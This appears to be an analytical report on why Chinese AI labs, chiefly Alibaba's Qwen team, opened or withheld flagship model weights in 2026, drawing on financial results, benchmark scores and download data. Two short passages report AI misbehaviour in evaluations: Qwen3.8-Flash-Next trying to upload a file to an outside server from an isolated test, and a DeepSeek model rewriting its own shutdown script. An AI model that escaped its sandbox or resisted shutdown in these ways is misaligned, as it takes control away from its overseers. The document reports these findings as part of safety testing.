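Economists call AI models and cloud computing complements, which means that people who get one free will buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002 as commoditising your complement, and Google followed it with Android, a free operating system that brought users to its search engine. The strategy suits Alibaba Cloud well in China, where the company has about 36 per cent of the cloud market and can expect to host many of the businesses that choose Qwen. Elsewhere it is a much smaller provider, and developers who use Qwen will more often rent chips from another company. Alibaba's cloud revenue has grown quickly since it began releasing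 Qwen models, but demand for AI computing has risen everywhere, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Qwen caused the growth.

### The companies' own reasons

In April, Alibaba Cloud said its Omni models were relatively unpopular with developers, citing Hugging Face download figures, according to a summary of South China Morning Post reporting by Hwang of the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Alibaba, which owns the Post, did not say it could no longer afford open flagships. Low demand may be why it did not publish Qwen3.5-Omni, but this is weak evidence of financial pressure, since a model that few people download also takes few sales from the paid service. It also does not explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen3.6-Plus.

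Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote on X that building a state-of-the-art flagship was always the top priority, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly important or urgent. This explains why the small open models came later than the flagship, but not why the flagship's weights were kept private.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, came closer to ChinaTalk's argument when he told analysts that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually switching to cloud APIs, and that Zhipu no longer needed open source to make its name overseas. Zhipu's 2025 accounts only partly support this. Cloud sales rose by 293 per cent to RMB 190 million, but CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) shows that on-premise revenue, from models installed on customers' own machines, also doubled and still made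 up 73.7 per cent of the total. The shift was clearer by March 2026, when API sales were running at $250 million a year, more than twice the company's total revenue in 2025.

That shift gave Zhipu a reason to want control over prices. Its gross margin on cloud sales was 18.9 per cent in 2025, which implies a margin of about 49 per cent on everything else. Each customer who moved from an installed model to the API was therefore buying a less profitable product, unless Zhipu could charge more for it.

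Chinese customers are evidently willing to pay for closed models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said it gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off Chinese users. By comparison, Zhipu and MiniMax together took in about $184 million in 2025. American services are largely unavailable in China, so a Chinese lab that closes its best model has some protection there from its strongest competitors.

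### Alibaba's accounts in 2026

Alibaba's plans for the cloud had become much more ambitious by the time it closed Qwen3.6-Plus. In March it formed a business group called Alibaba Token Hub to sell access to models, under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. On an earnings call that month, Wu gave priority to "the most intelligent models", according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, and managers expected model services to become the cloud unit's largest product. Alibaba also raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34 per cent. A news report carried by The Edge Singapore linked the closings to this restructuring and to weakness in the company's online shopping business.

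In May, Alibaba (2026) confirmed a target of more than $100 billion in cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years. It also forecast that AI model and application services would reach RMB 30 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Cloud revenue in the September quarter was far below the $100 billion target, at an annual rate of about $36 billion, even including what Alibaba's other divisions paid.

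Alibaba (2026) began reporting its AI labs and applications as a separate division in its June-quarter results. The division includes the model labs, the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. Figures for the following quarter come from the Tencent News article *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Amounts are in billions of RMB, and profit and loss are adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax, amortisation and some unusual items.

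| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related products within that revenue | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud and computing profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI labs and applications revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AI labs and applications loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash outflow | 44.7 | 34.5 |

In both quarters, Alibaba's labs and applications lost more than its cloud business made. Alibaba was also spending so much on data centres that it was using up cash. This supports the view that it needed more income from AI. Even if model and application services reach RMB 30 billion a year, the resulting RMB 7.5 billion a quarter, before costs, would be less than the labs and applications lost in either quarter.

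Free weights did not cause most of those losses, though. Alibaba attributed the wider year-on-year loss in September to heavier investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app. Answering each question in the app uses computing time, whether or not the model is also on Hugging Face.

The two quarters are also a rough test of how opening a flagship affects sales. Alibaba kept its strongest models closed throughout the first and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in the middle of the second. Revenue from AI-related products rose by 45 per cent between the quarters, and the cloud division's annual growth rose from 45 to 53 per cent. Demand was already rising, and the new licence restricted large hosting businesses, so these figures do not show that opening the model increased sales. If Alibaba lost customers by opening it, the loss was too small to show in these figures.

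Alibaba could also afford to wait for a return. It held RMB 474.5 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, enough for about ten more quarters at the same rate of outflow. Its shopping business made an adjusted profit of RMB 39.7 billion that quarter, nearly three times what the AI labs and applications lost. In November Wu kept the targets of more than $100 billion in outside cloud revenue and a 20 per cent profit margin by 2030, and predicted that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028. New export rules on computing power had made these plans less certain, and Wu said Alibaba might reduce its long-term investment. Alibaba had good reasons to want more money from its models in 2026, but its accounts show no financial need to withhold them.

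### Junyang Lin's departure

Some commentators looked for the explanation inside the Qwen team. Junyang Lin, its technical lead, had been central to its open releases since 2024. On 4 March 2026, Beijing time, he wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Several colleagues also announced they were leaving, including Binyuan Hui, who led work on Qwen's coding models, and Bowen Yu, who led the later stages of training.

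Willison (2026) collected these facts the same day in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, partly from a report by the Chinese business site 36Kr. Wu addressed an emergency meeting of the lab at about 1 p.m. An hour later, Lin told the team on WeChat to carry on as planned, without saying whether a return was possible. Team members told 36Kr that they had worked with far fewer resources than their competitors.

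The reason for the resignation is much less certain. Willison thought the trigger was a reorganisation that put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but had not confirmed it. In April, aiproem described a "philosophical clash" between Lin, who believed in open source, and Wu, who wanted to make more money from AI. The newsletter called this confirmed without saying who confirmed it. The South China Morning Post reported only that the departure had prompted speculation about a change of strategy.

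Lin's resignation is weak evidence of which models Alibaba would publish next, even if a dispute over open source caused it. The theory looks plausible because Alibaba created Token Hub in the same month and closed Qwen3.5-Omni at the end of it. But Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was there, and it first published a Max model's weights five months after the resignation.

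### GLM-5-Turbo, MiniMax M2.7 and the mixed strategy

Alibaba was not the first Chinese lab to close a major new model that spring. In March Zhipu launched GLM-5-Turbo, a version of GLM-5 adapted for long coding tasks, and kept the weights private. It sold the model with a subscription that cost 20 per cent more than its existing coding plan and gained 400,000 users in 20 days. On 18 March MiniMax released M2.7, also as a closed model, although its previous two, M2 and M2.5, had been open. According to the article on ciw.news, MiniMax made the change because free models had attracted developers and, now that it was a public company, its shareholders expected income from them.

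Both labs soon published strong models again. MiniMax released the weights of M2.7, although businesses still needed its written permission to use them. GLM-5-Turbo appears to have stayed closed, but in June Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, its most powerful model yet, and promised to make it open source within days. Zhipu's shares closed 32.8 per cent higher that Monday, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. Investors may have been reacting mainly to Washington, which had just ordered the suspension of leading American models overseas, but they evidently did not see free weights as a reason to sell.

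This sequence is evidence against the claim that labs can no longer afford openness. Zhipu and MiniMax had much less money than Alibaba and no large cloud business to support their models. They closed models slightly earlier than Alibaba, as one would expect, but they resumed publishing weights while Alibaba's flagship was still closed. Their finances had not changed enough in three months to explain the reversal.

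Other Chinese companies had sold closed models all along. Tencent and Baidu offered their flagship language models through their own services, and ByteDance kept its leading image and video generators closed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites technicians at Moonshot, who said during a visit in May that the company's researchers favoured open models because of what they could build with them, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones.

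A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article agreed that the industry was moving towards closed models but expected the change to take years and end in a mix of open and closed models. The reader thought China might still produce far more open models than the United States. The Taipei Times (2026) made a similar forecast on 19 April, describing closed flagships as a way out of China's price wars but still expecting open models to dominate for years. Alibaba later published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and then withheld those of Qwen4-Max, which fits this forecast better than the wholesale closing announced in ChinaTalk's title.

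The August licence also addresses the weakest point in the old strategy by letting Alibaba ask large hosting companies for a share of their income from Qwen3.8-Max in return for permission to host it. Zhipu planned a similar arrangement for its closed models. If hosts agree to pay, a lab can recover some of its training costs from a flagship that most other businesses are still free to download and use.

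## The view that competition will keep flagship weights coming

Competition might explain why Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, a decision that is hard to explain financially because its AI labs and applications were losing billions. Developers value open weights because they can adapt the model and choose where to run it, so a lab that publishes its best model should attract some developers away from a lab that keeps its best model closed. The closed lab then has a reason to open its next flagship. On this view, closings like April's are temporary as long as one strong rival keeps publishing.

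Commentators tend to assume this argument without making it. The Batch comes closest to making it in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The article describes how Moonshot and Zhipu took turns leading in open-weight models while Alibaba kept its best models closed, and it presents the August release as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot. Chan, an expert quoted by Scientific American, applies similar reasoning to American labs, saying they could lose ground if developers worldwide find Chinese models the easiest to adopt. Landay, another expert quoted there, also expects more pressure on the leading companies, but thinks the next open models may come from those companies rather than from Alibaba or Moonshot.

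*Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes an earlier case in which Baidu moved from a closed strategy to publishing the weights of some of its flagship models. Baidu did so after DeepSeek's success, which fits the argument that competition encourages labs to release flagship weights.

### When a rival's open model matters

The pressure on a lab depends on how good the rival's model is. Suppose a lab's closed flagship has 1,000 customers, each worth $50 a month in profit. Opening the model would bring in 400 more customers but cut the monthly profit per customer to $30, because other hosts could undercut the lab. The lab earns $50,000 a month with the model closed and would earn $42,000 with it open, so it keeps the model closed.

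Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model. The customers who most want weights leave, and the closed flagship is left with 700 customers and $35,000. If opening the flagship would keep 1,200 customers, it would bring in $36,000, slightly more than keeping it closed. If the rival's model is clearly worse, perhaps only 100 customers leave, and the lab still does better by keeping its flagship closed, which brings in $45,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument's prediction that a lab should withhold a flagship that is well ahead of the open competition and publish one that is not.

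A lab also has to benefit from the users it wins by releasing weights. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it built one of its top products on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune (2026). But a company that runs downloaded weights on its own or rented machines need not buy anything from Moonshot, so a lab can gain many users through open weights but few paying customers.

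Users are also slow to switch models. A company that has fine-tuned a Qwen model has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing before it can move to another model, so a rival's release may take months to draw users away from Alibaba.

### Rivals opened in April and Alibaba did not

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the day Alibaba previewed Qwen3.6-Max. DeepSeek launched V4 and published its weights four days later, according to Own Your Mind's *Three Bets on Open Weights*. Moonshot raised its prices, while DeepSeek cut them. Alibaba's closed flagship ranked twelfth on the independent index that the article uses.

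Qwen3.6-Max-Preview launched with the top score on six tests of agentic coding, according to Rowe (2026), in *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview Challenges GPT-5.4 on Agentic Coding*. It held that lead for barely a week. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 67.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with Qwen's 65.4, and Kimi K2.6 scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, compared with Qwen's 57.3. Labs run these tests under different conditions, so gaps of two points mean little, but Alibaba was clearly not far ahead of the models anyone could download.

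If competition quickly pushed labs to release weights, Alibaba would have opened its next flagship, but it kept the weights private when it launched Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May. *The Stack Completes*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI, reports that the model regained a narrow lead, scoring 69.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 60.6 on SWE-bench Pro. A defender of the competition view could say that Alibaba closed the model because it was ahead again. That doesn't explain why it also kept the April preview closed, unless it regarded the preview as unfinished and never considered publishing it.

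### Kimi K3 and the opening of Qwen3.8-Max

Moonshot put much more pressure on Alibaba on July 16, when it introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, image input and a million-token context window. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* calls it the first open model in the three-trillion class. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new users. A China AI expert quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw the model as a risky attempt to shed Chinese models' image as a cheap alternative.

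*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its training software. Its Chinese announcement, *Kimi K3开放日* (月之暗面), says the company wanted to speed the spread of frontier AI and support research on artificial general intelligence. Anyone may use the model internally or build it into a product for end users, but other uses are subject to the licence.

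Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, within days of K3's launch, and promised to publish the weights. The Qwen team called the model "second only to Fable 5", Anthropic's latest, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* that the team showed no test results. Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 5.4 per cent on Monday, 20 July.

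The full launch of Qwen3.8-Max followed on 2 or 3 August. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* describes the plan to publish the weights the following week as a change of business strategy. The Batch says the weights were out within a week of the launch.

Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 on key tests, according to *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026). But Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave it 58 points on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for K3 and 47 for Qwen3.7-Max. That put it fifth overall and second among open models. It ranked first among all models on a test of simulated banking requests. Alibaba charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, but the model used so many tokens that the average task on the index cost $1.13, compared with $0.86 for K3.

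As the competition view predicts, Alibaba opened its flagship's weights just after a rival announced a slightly stronger open-weight model, even though Alibaba's flagship was much better than the one it had in May. The licence is further evidence that Alibaba had Moonshot in mind, because it requires companies to credit the model at the same monthly user and revenue thresholds as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5. Forkast reads Alibaba's terms as an attempt to capture a platform. That is compatible with the competition view, since a lab can give weights away to win developers while requiring large rival hosts to ask for permission.

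The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Shanghai conference had a fixed date and both companies had reason to announce their models that week. Alibaba cannot have trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in response to K3, since only days separated the two announcements. It could have decided to open the model in that time, or weeks earlier, perhaps after Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 in June. The Batch quotes no explanation from Alibaba.

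### The same pressure in November, with the opposite result

Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a hosted service on 23 October. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, in which a lab teaches a trained model to carry out tasks. Moonshot promised there to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

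Eleven days after that report, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept it closed. Much as in the summer, Moonshot had a new open flagship and Alibaba had no clear lead. Qwen4-Max beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE 1.1 by 75.7 to 74.2. But it scored only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot's own figure for K3.1 Pro on that test is 65.7, still far ahead of Qwen4-Max.

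Alibaba competed on price. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10 on Moonshot's own service, according to Willison (2026). Alibaba also says Qwen4-Max needs fewer tokens, which cut the average cost per task on one internal test from $4.43 to $1.67. A developer who only wants API access may prefer a cheap closed model to a more expensive open one, and few developers can run a model with trillions of weights themselves. Moonshot may therefore put pressure on Alibaba without leading it to publish weights.

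At the launch, Alibaba promised to open small and mid-sized Qwen4 models. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December under Apache 2.0. It accepts text, images and video and has a native context window of more than a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that some developers had hoped for a successor to the popular Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen4-35B-A3B instead has the same total and active parameter counts as the model Alibaba opened on 16 April, two weeks after closing Qwen3.6-Plus.

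The small model is good. On the current version of Artificial Analysis's index, it scores 25, five points more than Qwen3.8-27B and the best result for any model under 150 billion parameters. It also beats the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six of the twelve tests in the published comparison. (Artificial Analysis has evidently changed its scale since August, when Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.)

Several developments since August could have made Alibaba more cautious about publishing its best model, though there is no direct evidence that any of them did. By the autumn, Dayiheng Liu had become head of Qwen's language models, which brought some clarity after repeated reorganisations, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during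 a test in an isolated environment. China also proposed export controls that month.

Keeping the design secret is a less likely reason for Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights. Constantin reported that Alibaba had already shown developers Qwen4's architecture in August, in the open Flash-Next. Concern about hacking doesn't explain why Alibaba and Moonshot acted differently either. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's attack skills. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot also cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, and it then published the weights.

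### Late weights and withheld weights

A lab that launches a flagship without open weights may still release them later. Moonshot sold both K3 and K3.1 Pro as hosted services for at least a week before it published their weights. The table shows the number of days between hosted launch and the release of the weights, up to 5 December.

| Model | Hosted launch | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
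| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April | 24 April | None |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May | Not published | 199 days so far |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2–3 August | By mid-August | One to two weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November | About 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Not published | 19 days so far |

Until the weights are released, everyone who wants the new model has to use the lab's own service, so the lab collects all the revenue while interest is highest. The delay also gives the lab time for safety tests and hosting companies time to prepare their software. DeepSeek released its weights without a delay, so the wait is at least partly a choice.

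Alibaba has gone nineteen days without releasing Qwen4-Max's weights, already longer than Moonshot waited with K3.1 Pro. The stronger reason to regard Qwen4-Max as closed is that in November Alibaba promised only small and mid-sized models. Moonshot, by contrast, gave a date for K3.1 Pro's weights when it launched the hosted model, and Alibaba itself said at the launch of Qwen3.8-Max that the weights would follow the next week. Alibaba could still release Qwen4-Max's weights later, as MiniMax did with M2.7, but developers have no commitment to plan around.

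A long enough delay would have much the same effect as closing. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest flagship for 99 days, so the 11-day wait for its weights was about a ninth of that time. Alibaba replaced Qwen3.7-Max after about 75 days and Qwen3.8-Max after about 105. If it published Qwen4-Max's weights after four months, it would probably already be selling a better model, and developers would get a large open model but not an open flagship. Competition might affect how long labs wait more than whether they publish.

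### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

DeepSeek has been the most dependable of the large Chinese labs in publishing weights, and it now has written conditions for withholding them. On 3 December it posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for a hosted service and a download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The approvals are separate because a company can filter what a hosted model does, but the filters do not come with the weights. In a recent outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without such safeguards and 12 per cent with them.

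The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety tests.
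- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier. DeepSeek has to analyse how close it comes to defined danger thresholds, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

Under this policy, if Moonshot publishes a more capable model, the bar for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can release more capable models of its own with little extra scrutiny. But a model that would put DeepSeek in the lead gets the extra checks, so the policy makes it easier for DeepSeek to match other labs' open models than to surpass them. If other labs adopted similar rules, they might all keep publishing strong models but hesitate to publish their strongest.

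The policy's status is unclear. The Chinese news site 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). V4 itself remains open. Concordia AI assessed a newer version, V4-Pro-0813, at DeepSeek's request, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The assessment shows that DeepSeek is seeking outside checks on its models, but not that this version's weights are public.

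### How much Alibaba's record can show

One reopening and one reclosing are very little evidence. Suppose one observer thinks Alibaba will open its flagship 80 per cent of the time when a rival has just opened a comparable one, and another thinks it will do so 20 per cent of the time. The first would give the August opening followed by the November closing a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The second would give it 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16, so neither observer has any reason to change their mind.

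With the closings of April and May included, the optimist now gives the whole record a probability of 0.0064 and the pessimist 0.1024, sixteen times as much. That ratio is too high, because the same company made all four decisions within seven months, and a single policy could account for both spring closings. An observer who expected Alibaba to open half the time would give the record a probability of 0.0625, not far below the pessimist's. Alibaba's behaviour is therefore strong evidence that rivals can't force it to open every flagship, but it doesn't show whether they put occasional pressure on it or almost none.

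Accounting for each model's quality helps the competition view only a little. The view then explains why Alibaba closed Qwen3.7-Max, which was narrowly ahead of the open models, and opened Qwen3.8-Max, which was narrowly behind them. It does not explain the April preview, and it does not easily explain why Qwen4-Max stayed closed despite losing badly to an open rival on one prominent test.

The argument is stronger as a forecast about Chinese labs as a group. Moonshot and DeepSeek published flagship weights in April, Moonshot again in July, Alibaba in August, and Moonshot again in November with K3.1 Pro. A developer willing to use any lab's model never had to wait long for another one. Alibaba's decisions in April and November did not interrupt that supply, and American and European labs have also released open models.

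But labs may be releasing weights for reasons other than rivalry. K3 was the strongest open model available when Moonshot published it, so Moonshot was not responding to a better one. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that American chip controls pushed Chinese companies towards open weights, because labs that could not get the best processors had to find more efficient designs and draw on researchers elsewhere. Moonshot says it developed K3 with limited computing power, and in July it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. A lab in that position benefits from letting other companies run its model on their servers, whatever its rivals do.

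Alibaba needs them less. It runs a large cloud business and has shipped 560,000 chips from its own design unit, T-Head, according to *The Stack Completes*. This would explain why Moonshot has been steadier than Alibaba, but it doesn't explain the August opening. With Qwen4, Alibaba has so far chosen to publish the weights of some models and sell access to its best ones, as *Scientific American* says OpenAI and Google do.

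## The view that small open models are what most builders need

Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba opened on 4 December while keeping Qwen4-Max closed, fits on a single 80 GB chip. A developer who uses only models of that size loses nothing directly when Alibaba withholds one with trillions of parameters. If most developers are in that position, closing the flagship does little harm to the open-weight ecosystem. According to traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, Hugging Face promoted its summer 2026 report with much the same premise, that the leading models are growing but small ones still dominate practical use. Alibaba's April promise of models in "developer-friendly sizes" suggests the company agrees, although the Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng did not think releasing smaller models was especially urgent.

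### Downloads and derivatives before the closing

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from just before April, tracking about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand have some interest in showing how far ahead China is, because their wider ATOM Project argues for more investment in American open models, but most of their data come from public counters on Hugging Face.

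Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. Up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand used monthly histories that the site gave them, after removing days with implausible spikes. Since then they have recorded the totals daily. They left out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. They counted derivatives using the label in which a developer names the model they started from. They ignored derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and copies that only convert a model to another file format.

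By one count, Qwen models had been downloaded 942.1 million times by March 2026, nearly twice the 476.0 million for Meta's Llama. The Qwen total is close to the billion Alibaba Cloud reported that spring and about three times Virtual Uncle's figure. Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new derivative models in February. Alibaba launched Qwen3.5 that month, which may have raised the figure, but Qwen's share had been at least 40 per cent since May 2025.

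Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 per cent of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February, six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Qwen had a significant lead in every size class except models above 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek led with 47 per cent of downloads.

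An appendix to the report lists the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026. The table shows the most downloaded Qwen model in each class.

| Size class | Top Qwen model | Downloads | Leader, if not Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 108M | |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8M | |
| 7–9B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8M | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 152.4M |
| 10–50B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.6M | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3M |
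| 50–100B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 15.3M | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 21.6M |
| 100–250B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.4M | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8M |
| Over 250B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8M | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8M |

The lists include 27 Qwen models with about 1.32 billion downloads in total. Models under 10B parameters accounted for 88 per cent of those downloads, while the 397B model, Alibaba's open flagship in February, accounted for 0.3 per cent. However, the 397B model had been available for only three months, and Qwen2.5 had been out since September 2024.

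The open models that Alibaba announced with Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and, so far, Qwen4 all have at least 27 billion parameters. Its last open models in the size range that people download most were the Qwen3.5 models of 2 March, from 0.8B to 9B. If builders need small models, a long gap in that range could matter more to them than the closing of Max.

### Automated downloads and private copies

Download counts can make small models look more important than they are, because automated tests add downloads that nobody uses and a heavily used model may be downloaded only once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) points out that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small 2022 model called OPT-125M every time its developers' automatic tests run. A company that tests its software 50 times a day, downloading Qwen3-0.6B each time, would add 18,250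 downloads a year. A hosting company that downloads the 397B model once and serves it to 10,000 customers would add one.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but argue that the other available measures of use show similar trends. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, tried to correct for the first problem using the site's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, which would cut the testing company's total from 18,250 to 365. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6 per cent of all downloads. For their rankings, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because old software keeps downloading old models.

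Small models still dominated downloads in 2025, when the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, compared with 326 million in 2023. The mean rose much faster, from 827 million to about 20 billion, because a minority of users had moved to very large models. The study covers every kind of model on the site, including image generators and speech recognisers, so its median is a poor guide to the size of a typical chatbot.

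Qwen looks less dominant in this study, with 4.6 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek. The period ended before much of Qwen's growth, and the ranking credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. An account run by users of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, came first with 16.4 per cent. The account republishes other developers' models in compressed form, so some of its downloads were of Qwen models. The study is therefore better evidence that people download small models than that they download Qwen.

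Models under 1B parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and models over 100B for 1 per cent. These figures are from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as cited in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, and 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022. People who download these models are mostly not choosing between a small Qwen and a large one, so Lambert and Brand's 75 per cent is the better figure for this argument.

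The same article has better evidence that people run small Qwen models themselves. Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, get about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Google's Gemma and more than five times as many as Llama.

Lambert and Brand break down downloads by model size but don't do the same for derivatives, so their 69 per cent figure is not direct evidence that people adapt small models. People very likely do adapt them, because small models need much less hardware. Full fine-tuning of an 8B model takes about 128 GB of memory, or two large GPUs, while the 397B model needs ten servers. Even training an adapter for the 397B model requires a machine that can hold all of its weights.

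### The models scientists choose

Published research is a useful check because a paper normally names the models its authors used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. A program trained on labelled examples then separated the models that authors had used from those they only mentioned. Another program removed statements that ChatGPT had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

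The study separates papers that use one family of models from those that use several. Using a single family means choosing it over the alternatives, while a comparison of ten models may include Qwen only for completeness. In the first half of 2026, 7,097 of the 16,125 single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 3,544 of those, or 49.9 per cent of open-weight selections and 22.0 per cent of all single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44.2 per cent, down from 80.9 per cent in 2023, and Llama had 8.6 per cent.

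Much of Qwen's share comes from China. Among papers that used a single model family in 2026, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for date and field. These estimates are rough, because authors' countries were known for only about 40 per cent of that year's Qwen papers.

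The study records model families but not sizes, so it can't show whether these scientists used a 7B model or a 235B one. Because publication takes months, most of the 2026 papers also describe experiments from before April. The study does show that many researchers rely on Qwen and would be affected if Alibaba stopped publishing weights altogether. AI researchers, at least, have not generally turned to closed models. At the most recent meetings of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review.

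### Work that needs a larger model

Some work is hard to do with a small model. An AI agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If a large model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a small one 97 per cent, and no mistake can be undone, the large model finishes 61 per cent of 50-step tasks and the small one 22 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their errors, so the gap is usually narrower. In April, Alibaba's open 35B model was about eight points behind the closed Max preview on SWE-bench Pro.

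Raw download counts cannot show how much people want large models, because few people can run them. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size and age. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

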